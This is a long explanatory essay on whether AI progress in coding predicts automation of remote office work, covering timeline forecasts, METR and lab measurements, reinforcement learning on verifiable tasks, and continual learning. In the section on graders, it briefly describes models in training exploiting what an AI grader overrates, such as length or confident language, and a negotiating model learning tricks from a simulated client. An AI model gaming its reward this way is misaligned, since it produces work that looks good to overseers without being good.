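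You can accept either argument without the other, and they predict different things about jobs like handling insurance claims. If the argument about research is right, AI might still be bad at handling claims when it automates coding, but improve very quickly afterward. If code is a general tool, coding agents should already be getting better at handling claims as they get better at coding.

### How good at coding an Automated Coder must be

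The AI Futures Model is the most detailed version of the argument about research. Its main variable is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted upwards for software improvements that get more out of the same chips. More effective compute lets AI automate more coding. Engineers can then build experiments faster, and the resulting software improvements raise effective compute again. Once an AI qualifies as an Automated Coder, research taste becomes the main source of further acceleration.

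To get a date, the forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They first based this estimate on the time horizon. METR measures the horizons of today's models, but the horizon an Automated Coder would need is a guess. Kokotajlo cut his guess from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months per doubling brings his date forward by about six months, although no measurement had changed.

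Different people's guesses can be much further apart. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) each estimated the time horizon that the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027* would need on an extended version of METR's tasks. Lifland's median was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was six weeks.

The shape of the trend matters even more than its end point. If every doubling takes the same time, the horizon never becomes infinite. Kokotajlo thinks AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length. On the natural reading of the time horizon, that requires an infinite horizon, so he expects the trend to bend upwards or jump at some point. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the single parameter controlling how sharply the trend bends could move the model's date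 for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely.

The forecasters came to share some of these worries. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project instead gave most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at an AI company work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. That figure would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

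Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. The table shows how the date changes if you change only the uplift and keep Kokotajlo's other two numbers.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Doublings needed | Uplift reaches 20 |
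| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04 | Bottom of METR's range | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.7 | September 2027 |

Even the most sceptical figure for today's uplift delays the date by only two years, which is an advantage over the time horizon. The doubling time has weaker support. It comes mainly from comparing two Anthropic surveys seven months apart. One gave a median uplift of 1.25 among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the other gave the average of 4. These are different statistics from different groups. Taken at face value, they imply that the uplift minus one doubles every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

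People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR cited the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, as well as its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The forecasters accept that Anthropic's employees probably exaggerate, but reply that this would create a rising trend only if the exaggeration were getting worse.

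The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it had just built an Automated Coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. I would find this agreement less convincing if the forecasters had seen the results while choosing the inputs. They say they mostly avoided looking, but admit they may have been biased without noticing. The methods also use the same model of effective compute growth, so an error in it would move all three dates together.

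A more basic problem, raised in a reader's comment on the August update, is that a large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without people. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding almost instantly and people have to do the remaining 5%. The team works 20 times faster, but it can't finish anything without the people. So an uplift of 20 could come from an Automated Coder or from a system that can't complete the work alone. The AI Futures Model assumes that the automated share of coding will eventually reach 100%, while in Kwa's model it approaches 100% but never reaches it.

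### From faster coding to better research

The next stage, the Superhuman AI Researcher, also requires research taste, which an Automated Coder doesn't need. It may use up to 5% of the company's computing power for coding and up to another 1% for choosing experiments.

Research taste matters so much in the model because experiments need chips. If a company can already think of more experiments than it can run, faster coding mostly adds to the number waiting, while better taste helps it learn more from each one it runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. A company whose AI had top-level taste could therefore learn far more with the same chips, which is the best reply to the objection that limited computing power will hold up progress.

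It is harder to estimate how fast AI will acquire research taste. The AI Futures Project originally based its estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. By August 2026 there was some direct evidence. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers, and Lifland raised his estimates slightly. These findings don't show how well the model would choose between two research programmes that each take a year to produce results.

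The model's forecasts after full automation depend on whether each improvement in taste makes the next one come sooner. Suppose better taste doubles the speed of research in six months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, as in the older *AI 2027* model, the next three take about 4.2, 2.9 and 2.1 months, and any number of doublings fits into 20 months. If each takes 20% longer, the next three take about 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 months, and research still speeds up, but the doublings no longer fit into a fixed period. The slower pattern was the median case in the December 2025 model. The doublings got shorter in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as fast as in *AI 2027*. These figures include only the effect of taste, and growth in computing power would speed up progress in every case.

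The last step, from the Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI, is the one that would let AI do an accountant's job, and it has the least evidence behind it. The forecasters guess how many further jumps in ability a system would need before it could do 95% of remote jobs, where each jump is as large as the gap between a median and a top human researcher. The AI Futures Project calls this translation from research ability to general ability very rough. The estimate uses no data on accounting, recruitment or insurance.

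| Quantity | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Time horizon of current models | METR's measurements |
| Time horizon of an Automated Coder | Guess |
| Current coding uplift | A METR study and staff surveys, which disagree |
| Growth of coding uplift | Staff surveys, adjusted by judgement |
| Uplift from an Automated Coder | 32 in the full model, which Kokotajlo lowers to 20 |
| Top researcher's taste compared with a median one's | Estimate of about four times |
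| Speed at which AI acquires taste | Progress on other measures and one preliminary evaluation |
| Distance from AI researcher to TED-AI | Guess |

The forecasters adjust what the model produces. Halstead, for example, sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, in case real research has slow steps that the model leaves out. He also caps the gap in many simulations to allow for faster chip production.

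There is still a decent qualitative argument for the last step. A company with thousands of excellent AI researchers could assign some of them to whatever its systems did badly. If its AI couldn't learn a firm's habits on the job, they could work on continual learning, and if it misread contracts, they could build better training data. The argument can hold even if coding skill doesn't carry over to accounting, but only if the obstacles to accounting are research problems that can be solved inside an AI company, and not, say, a shortage of records that accounting firms refuse to share.

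### The superhuman coder of *AI 2027*

The original scenario's superhuman coder was a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder, but neither definition included research taste. Lifland and Jurkovic still expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading AI company, which made the step from coding to research look short.

One of their two methods extrapolated the trend in time horizon. The other started from RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning engineering, and estimated when AI would reach about the level of the best humans on it. They then added time for what the test leaves out. Lifland's median was three months for handling very large codebases, six for working from a vague description without ready-made tests, and about seven for becoming fast and cheap enough, all at the 2024 rate of progress. He allowed five and a half months for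 gaps nobody had thought of. The list fairly describes what separates a good benchmark score from an engineer's job, but most of its numbers are judgements.

Critics focused on the assumption that doublings of the time horizon might get shorter. Lifland gave this a 45% chance, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, an unlimited number take 45 months in total. Starting from March 2025, the horizon would become infinite at the end of 2028 whether AI could initially manage tasks of 15 minutes or 15 seconds, so the measured starting point has little effect on this branch of the forecast.

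The code also contained a mistake. The forecasters meant to interpolate only the part of the research speed-up that came from AI, but the program interpolated the whole figure. With a speed-up of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the program produced 3.06. The error made AI look far more helpful in the years before the milestone than the forecasters intended, and it moved the median by about nine months.

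After changes in May 2025, Lifland's median dates from both methods were two years later. The newer AI Futures Model also includes the chips needed for experiments, which the old one left out, and the AI Futures Project says this alone added about a year. These corrections weaken the case for 2027 much more than the claim that automated coding would speed up research, which the forecasters kept in the new model.

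### What the laboratories have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for outsiders to track how much AI research is done by AI. The company's headline figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. The AI "leads" at AL4, where it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4 in August, so people were still directing the AI closely in most of it. Anthropic found no area of work at AL5, where the AI would also spot the problem and decide what to do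 about it.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come partly from where the line between the levels falls. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to that level. The 26% figure is also weak evidence of how many researchers Anthropic could do without, since every task it counts still had a supervisor.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian report on the announcement, notes that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months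 had needed at least one human intervention. A system that needs occasional help is still useful, but a company couldn't replace the rest of its staff with it.

*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. In June, their total had been below the human one, though these figures measure effort rather than results. The median researcher using coding agents consumed more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. An AI company may find that worthwhile for a researcher, but at $600 a day, 250 days of work would cost $150,000, more than many firms pay an accountant.

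The agents now work in every phase of research, from building datasets to communicating findings, but they rarely do high-level planning. They also find some coding difficult. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. An Automated Coder would have to handle that software too.

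All these figures come from companies that sell the systems, and they use different definitions, so comparing Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 3.1 workdays doesn't show which company is ahead. The figures all show coding agents taking on longer pieces of research while people still decide what the research is for.

### Scarce chips and the feedback loop

Whether this leads to rapid acceleration depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with chips. Kwa's model makes the trade-off unusually clear. It treats research output as

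(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is human labour, f is the share of tasks that AI has automated and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power each contribute. When AI automates half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so their labour counts double. Near the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2 and ζ about 0.7.

| Share of tasks automated | Effective labour | Research output |
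| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.5 |

On these numbers, automating 99% of the work multiplies research output by only 2.5 if the company gets no new chips. But Kwa assumes that computing power will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which by itself would nearly double output each year. His median forecast is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032, even though he assumes that people will always have something left to do and leaves out superhuman research taste.

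This is good support for part of the view. If Kwa is right, AI research will become almost fully automated within several years, and his forecast doesn't depend on any of the bolder assumptions in the AI Futures Model. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But he doesn't try to forecast how quickly superintelligence would follow, and his model doesn't cover other remote jobs.

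People who have looked at evidence from inside the companies also disagree about how strong the feedback loop is. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues argued that the loops were not yet strong enough, and Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. METR's November report reached the opposite conclusion about the doubling. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause.

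METR's doubling is hard to reconcile with the middle of Kwa's ranges. Doubling research output through labour alone would require 32 times as much labour, which means automating about 97% of the work, and Kwa put the automated share at 25% to 50% in January. Perhaps labour matters more than he assumed, or AI is helping in other ways, such as by choosing better experiments. Or the doubling may be partly illusory. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

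ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. Anthropic redacted some information partly because it feared showing competitors how to go faster, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause of the speedup will compound.

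A single doubling in speed doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. If AI gave Anthropic one large boost by removing the delay in writing code, progress could stay at the new speed until something else removed the next delay. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. For the research argument to work, AI has to keep removing such bottlenecks, including the ones that involve judgement. METR thinks the pace could, by default, increase further. Its May review also said that substantial acceleration could begin well before full automation, so the absence of an Automated Coder is only weak evidence that acceleration is far off.

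### Code as a general tool

The other argument for coding as a leading indicator is based on the tools coding agents share with remote workers, not on a feedback loop. A coding agent can read files, run programs, search the web and call other companies' software. Remote workers do most of their work through the same channels, even if they use a mouse where the agent would write a script.

In the accountant's week, for example, an agent could download the bank records, match them to invoices, find the payment without a receipt, email the manager and enter the result in the accounts. It could also write a small program to check that the totals balance. None of this is software engineering in the usual sense, but it relies on the same method of planning, acting, reading error messages and trying again, which coding agents already use. On this view, programmers got useful agents first because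 they were willing to put up with a command line and already had their work in files, and other professions are mainly waiting for agents to be better connected to their software.

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, made a bold version of this claim in its January 2026 essay *2026: This is AGI*. It defined AGI as the ability to figure things out, and treated agents that can work for a long time as functionally AGI, with coding agents as the first example. This definition is far looser than any test based on 95% of remote jobs. Sequoia also invests in companies that build and sell AI, so the essay is better evidence of what investors are betting on than of what agents can do. Investors aren't the only ones who think this way. Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model best known for its coding, met OpenAI's definition of AGI.

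OpenAI's own experience gives the argument some support. Agents there have taken over troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do. This was other employees' remote work, although it is technical and close to coding. OpenAI also found that use of coding agents was growing faster among its researchers than among its other teams. The other teams may have less work that suits the agents, or they may be slower to change their habits.

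The usual reply is that access to a tool doesn't bring the skill to use it well, and that agents are less competent outside coding. An agent can open the accountant's contract, which is part lease and part service, and post an entry in seconds, but the accountant is paid for knowing what the entry should be. If the agent gets it wrong, the accounts can still balance, so the program it wrote to check the totals won't find the mistake.

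## The view that coding is an unusually easy case

If the accountant books that contract wrongly, he may not find out until the auditors ask about it months later. A programmer who makes a mistake often finds out within seconds, because the program crashes or fails a test. Some people think this difference explains most of AI's progress in coding. AI companies improve their models by letting them practise and rewarding whatever works, and a computer can check code far more easily than most office work. If this view is right, progress in coding is a poor guide to when AI could do the accountant's job.

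### How a model practises on code

A company first trains a language model to predict text, much of it from the internet, and then trains it further by having it attempt tasks. When a program can score the results, researchers call this second step reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought this method had become the major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

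For a bug in a program, the practice works roughly like this:

1. The company gives the model the faulty program and a description of the problem.
2. The model attempts the repair many times, perhaps 100, each time in a separate copy of the program.
3. A computer runs the same tests on every attempt and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any of them fails.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the others.

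Suppose 3 of the 100 attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.03. A common version of the algorithm weights each attempt by its reward minus the average, so each success gets a weight of +0.97 and each failure gets −0.03. Nobody has to show the model how to fix the bug, and the company can repeat the process with thousands of other bugs.

If all 100 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing. The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before practice can help. Partial credit, such as a small reward for each test that passes, makes this easier.

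In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy described working at OpenAI on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He was skeptical of the trend of training AI on games because he wanted something more like an accountant. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it rarely earned a reward. He now thinks the project was much too early, because such an agent has to be built on top of a language model.

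Karpathy also thinks the method is crude even when it works. The algorithm reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including wrong turns the model happened to recover from. A person would review the work and decide which parts had gone well, but the model gets only a single number at the end. Karpathy compares this to sucking supervision through a straw. Companies can tolerate it in coding because attempts are cheap and they can run many of them.

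### Practising a marketing plan

Willison (2025) also quotes Karpathy's three conditions for AI to practise a task. The model must be able to start again, make many attempts and get a reward for them. The table applies these conditions to a software repair and two office tasks.

| Condition | Repairing a program | Writing a marketing plan | Negotiating with a client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting again | Restore the saved copy | Customers have already seen the first campaign | The client remembers the last offer |
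| Making many attempts | Hundreds at once | One per market and season | One per contract |
| Getting a reward | Run the tests | Wait for sales figures, which also depend on competitors | Score the price, but not the client's goodwill |

An AI can make 100 attempts at a ten-minute bug fix in parallel and finish them all in ten minutes. If a marketing plan takes three months to show results, a company would need 100 similar markets to test 100 plans at once, or 25 years to test them one after another. Even then, sales might rise because a competitor raised its prices, and the training algorithm would reinforce a bad plan.

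A company could have a second AI model play the client in a negotiation, which would make it easy again to run many attempts. But the first model would learn what works on the simulated client. If that client gives in whenever someone mentions a rival offer, the model will probably mention rival offers to real clients too, some of whom will walk away.

A computer can check some work outside software, and it can't check everything a software engineer does. There is almost as clear a test for whether the accountant has matched payments to invoices correctly as there is for a program, but there is no clear test for the argument the engineer made on Friday for abandoning her own tool. So AI might take over parts of accounting early, and an AI that writes excellent code might still be unable to do all of the engineer's job.

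Even people who expect rapid progress partly accept the view that coding is an unusually easy case. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he expected AI to do coding end to end within one or two years. He gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Apart from disasters such as a war over Taiwan, his main doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

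### Text, tools and customers

Karpathy called coding the "perfect first thing" for language models because programmers already work in text and there is a great deal of code for models to learn from. Programmers also have tools that an agent can use as they are. For example, existing software shows a programmer exactly which lines of a program an agent has edited. No comparable tool shows what an agent has moved in a set of slides, so someone has to build one first.

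Other computer work has no such stock of examples. As of June 2025, companies had no large collection of recordings of people using ordinary software (Patel, 2025). An agent that uses a screen also has to process images, which takes more computing power than processing text. It may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task properly.

Mistakes in code are usually easy to undo as well. A programmer can test a change on a copy of the program and go back to the previous version if it doesn't work. An agent that sends a client the wrong price can apologise, but the client has still seen the price.

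AI developers also write code themselves, so they notice when a model codes badly and know what a good result looks like. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, adds that AI companies have worked on coding more than on any other skill because training works well there, programmers' high pay makes for a large market, and the companies badly want to automate their own research. This weakens the case that coding is special, because if part of its lead comes from effort, a company could put the same effort into other work, such as processing insurance claims.

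Patel wasn't convinced that text explained much either. He had tried for years to get models to tidy up interview transcripts and pick clips from them, which is also text work. His friend Andy Matuschak had tried to get models to write good flashcards by giving them examples, training them further and letting them look things up, but was never satisfied. Karpathy admitted he didn't have a very good answer, though he thought code was more structured than other text.

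The lack of a test may be a better explanation. Nobody can write a program that checks whether a clip will interest Patel's audience, so a model can't practise choosing clips the way it practises fixing bugs. Miessler argues more simply in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* that Patel wasn't using the tools fully and that a hundred hours of tinkering wasn't enough. Matuschak's long list of attempts makes this explanation harder to believe, but two people's frustration with the models of 2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

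### An employee who improves over months

Patel's main argument is that models lack continual learning. His video editors became extremely good because they noticed small things for themselves, such as what his audience liked and how to work faster. He rated the models of June 2025 at about five out of ten on his transcript and clip tasks, and they did not improve with use. If he rewrote a model's paragraph, it made better suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned by the end of the session.

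Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. No beginner could play Charlie Parker from written instructions, however good they were. A company could instead build a training environment for each part of an editor's work, but nobody had to do that for the human editors. He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

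In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. The AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this reply shows where he disagrees with people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years. He argues that it wouldn't be worth building a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. Human workers are valuable, in his view, because they don't need a special training programme for each task.

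This would hold up an editor more than a programmer if, as Patel suggested to Amodei, a company's code acts as a memory outside the model. An agent that has never worked at the company can read the code and learn much of what a new engineer would take months to learn. An accountant has records too, but they may not show that one manager answers only by phone, or why last year's auditors objected to a particular supplier.

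Karpathy says language models lack something like sleep. He thinks people build up a record of the day while awake and somehow distil it into long-term knowledge at night. A language model has something like the daytime record, but it starts every new session from the same place. He imagines models that review what happened and store it in a small set of adjustments for each user.

### How Karpathy and Patel have changed their minds

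In October 2025 Karpathy said that it would take about a decade to make agents work like employees or interns. He was also unimpressed by coding agents. He had just written about 8,000 lines of unusual code for a small chatbot, and the agents kept trying to replace parts of it with more conventional code. He found them useful for routine programs and called the rest of their output "slop".

Two months later he had reversed his view of coding agents. Wiblin quotes him as writing, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer," and comparing the change to a magnitude-9 earthquake. According to Analytics Drift's *Karpathy Declares Vibe Coding Obsolete, Introduces Agentic Engineering*, he wrote about 80% of his code himself in November and delegated about 80% to agents in December.

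The reversal counts against Karpathy's forecast, because he had told Patel that the agents' trouble with original code was one reason for his long timelines. But it fits his explanation of why coding came first fairly well, since coding should progress quickly under his conditions for practice. He kept that explanation. He had an AI model write *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which summarizes a talk from that spring. The copy on MarketNews contrasts traditional software, which automates what people can specify, with language models, which automate what people can verify.

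Patel has changed his mind less. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for invoices, and that by 2032 it would learn on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work. In December he thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, even if companies released early versions in 2026. By February 2026 he rated models about seven out of ten at choosing clips, up from five for his transcript and clip tasks the previous June. He still hired people, because he couldn't help the models get better.

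Events since then have counted partly against Patel. Wiblin found no progress on continual learning that could explain the jump in coding agents' abilities in late 2025. He thinks more data and computing power made the models less likely to fail at any one step of a long task. Greenblatt had predicted something like this in a reply to Patel, arguing that on most useful tasks agents were held back by being too easily confused, not by a lack of learning on the job.

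Revenue has also grown faster than Patel expected. In December 2025 he thought that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and be starting to earn hundreds of billions of dollars. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for annualized revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. So AI can be worth a great deal without learning on the job. But when Patel looked in October 2025, coding dominated the companies' revenue from selling developers access to their models, and $200 billion is only 0.4% of the $50 trillion he says employers pay in wages.

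### Graders for work without tests

A company can run the training loop with scores from a second model instead of a program that gives a yes-or-no answer. For a marketing plan, it could write criteria such as a realistic budget and a clear description of the customers, and have the second model score each plan out of ten. The algorithm can use these scores as easily as it uses test results. If this works well enough, marketing becomes a little more like coding, and so does most other work that produces a document.

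However, the grader has to remain reliable during training. A model that makes thousands of attempts will find whatever the grader overrates, such as length, confident language or a budget that only looks realistic. Greenblatt thinks current AI has two main weaknesses as a learner: its judgement of its own work is not reliable enough when it is optimizing for a good score, and it learns too little from each attempt. He thinks both are differences of degree and that AI is improving at both.

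The available results are promising but rely on AI graders. One example is GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-specified tasks from 44 professions. Wiblin reports that by mid-2026 graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. Human experts graded the answers when the test came out, but AI models graded the later results, and people might be less generous.

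Another test comes closer to measuring judgement. In cases where Anthropic's researchers thought they had gone in the wrong direction, Claude Mythos suggested a better one 64% of the time. Where they thought they had chosen well, it did so only 20% of the time. Here too, an AI judged the suggestions, but it knew how the research had turned out, whereas a grader of marketing plans usually wouldn't know how the plans had turned out.

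Amodei relies less on graders than on generalisation, meaning that practice on some tasks improves performance on others. He compares today's training to the early history of language models. GPT-1, trained on a narrow set of stories, did poorly on other kinds of text, and models began to generalise with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the internet. He expects training to start generalising in the same way as companies extend it from maths competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He told Patel that skills already carried over from work a computer can check to work it can't.

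According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, enthusiasm faded during 2025 partly because practice on maths and code hadn't carried over to messier work as people in the industry had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". METR later found that its staff had no use for any of the evaluations AI models designed, which suggests the problem hadn't gone away a year later.

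Patel also points out that the companies pay for training environments in which models practise using web browsers and building financial models in Excel. He argues that they wouldn't bother if they expected to soon have a model that learned on the job. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a company might teach Excel during training for other reasons. It might be more efficient to teach it once than for every customer, as Patel acknowledges, or the company might want the variety and not care much about Excel, as Amodei says.

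### Whether a longer memory would be enough

A model might not need to change permanently if it could keep everything it had seen in its context, the text it can use at one time. Amodei thinks broad training and a long context may be enough for most of what he expects from AI. He says a context of a million tokens can hold days of human learning and might even be enough to reach what he calls a "country of geniuses."

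At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, a million tokens would cover about 167 hours, or one working month. Patel's test is whether he would prefer an AI or a human editor after working with each for six months. Six months of work would take about six million tokens, not counting video. That is only six times as much, but Patel noted that context lengths had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then stayed at about that scale for a couple of years. Users also complained that models got worse as the context filled up. Amodei called both engineering problems.

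Context does have one large advantage over training, which is that the model stores far more information about each token. Patel calculated that Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters stored about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token it saw during initial training. It keeps about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares what a model retains from training to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and what it has in context to working memory. This is why a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context.

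Memory files are a simpler substitute. An agent can write notes for its next session, or a program can replace a long session with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. A better summary would fix that problem, but he doubts it would be enough for editing, where much of what his editors know would be hard for anyone to write down.

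Amodei gave even odds that an AI would match the six-month human editor in one to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2029. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning in one or two years. He offered no measurements for either forecast. An author of *AI 2027* who replied to Patel gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028. He described a clumsier route, in which a company retrains its model on what happened at work, first weekly and eventually daily. But he mostly expected automated AI research to speed up the solution, so his date also depends on the feedback loop.

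Patel finds that last step implausible because he doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems already help with research without that ability, and a tool can help build something with abilities the tool lacks.

### Limits that have already fallen

Wiblin notes that throughout the early 2020s people kept predicting that AI would hit a wall, and that it never did. In October 2025, interviews on Patel's podcast suggested that AI would need to be far more reliable, or to learn continually, before it could do significant jobs, but within two months programmers were giving agents whole projects.

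Patel accepts much of this. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he writes, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Researchers had since overcome the obstacles he had worried about, such as reasoning and learning from a few examples, but most of that work had not been automated. He concludes that jobs require more than he had realised, and he expects to conclude the same thing again in 2030.

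That is a fair lesson from the last few years, but it makes his view hard to test. If AI learns on the job by 2030 and still can't replace an accountant, he can name another missing ability, and if it does replace the accountant, he was wrong about the date. Knowing whether AI is improving faster at tidy tasks or messy ones would be more useful, but Wiblin points out that nobody has a measure that can compare the two.

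### What to expect if coding is special

Unlike the argument that code is a general tool, this view predicts uneven progress on insurance claims. AI should improve much more at the parts of a claim that a computer can check, such as whether dates and amounts agree, than at deciding whether a claimant is telling the truth. Karpathy expects call-centre work to be among the first jobs that AI changes, because the calls are short and similar and the worker needs little outside knowledge. This work would be easier for AI to practise than most professional work, even though it isn't much like programming.

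The views also differ on dates. The *AI 2027* author thought the superhuman coder would arrive at roughly the same time as an AI that could do Patel's taxes. If coding is unusually easy, the coder could arrive years earlier, and AI might not catch up quickly on other work unless companies find good graders for it. A model trained mostly on code and maths that handled claims well without further training would be strong evidence against the view that coding is unusually easy.

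An insurer could test Patel's version before either milestone is reached. It could start an AI and a new claims handler on the same day, give them the same files and colleagues, and compare their work after a week and again after six months. The AI might well be ahead after a week, but if Patel is right, the person should have overtaken it by six months.

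## The view that replacing tasks does not replace workers

Suppose the insurer finds that its AI does nine-tenths of the work better than the new claims handler. The insurer still needs the handler for the other tenth. Some economists and computer scientists expect this to be the normal result of automation for a long time. They think AI's effect on the economy depends on whole jobs and how companies organise them, so neither a brilliant coding agent nor a high score on office tasks shows when remote workers will be replaced, or how many.

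This view does not depend on whether coding is an easy case. Even if AI learned every office task as readily as it learned to code, it would probably learn some of them last, and what happened to the workers would depend on those.

### What one slow part does to a job

If AI does a share s of a job k times faster than the worker did, and the worker does the rest at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

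1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If an engineer spends 16 of her 40 hours writing code, s is 0.4. An agent that codes ten times as fast cuts the 16 hours to 1.6, but the other 24 remain. She finishes in 25.6 hours, about 1.6 times as fast as before.

| Share of the job AI does | Gain if AI is 10 times faster | Gain if AI is instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
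| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit |

A better coding agent would hardly help this engineer, because even an instant one would only raise her speedup from 1.6 to 1.7. Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law, and economists call the part that slows down the rest a weak link. The employer can do without the worker only in the last row of the table.

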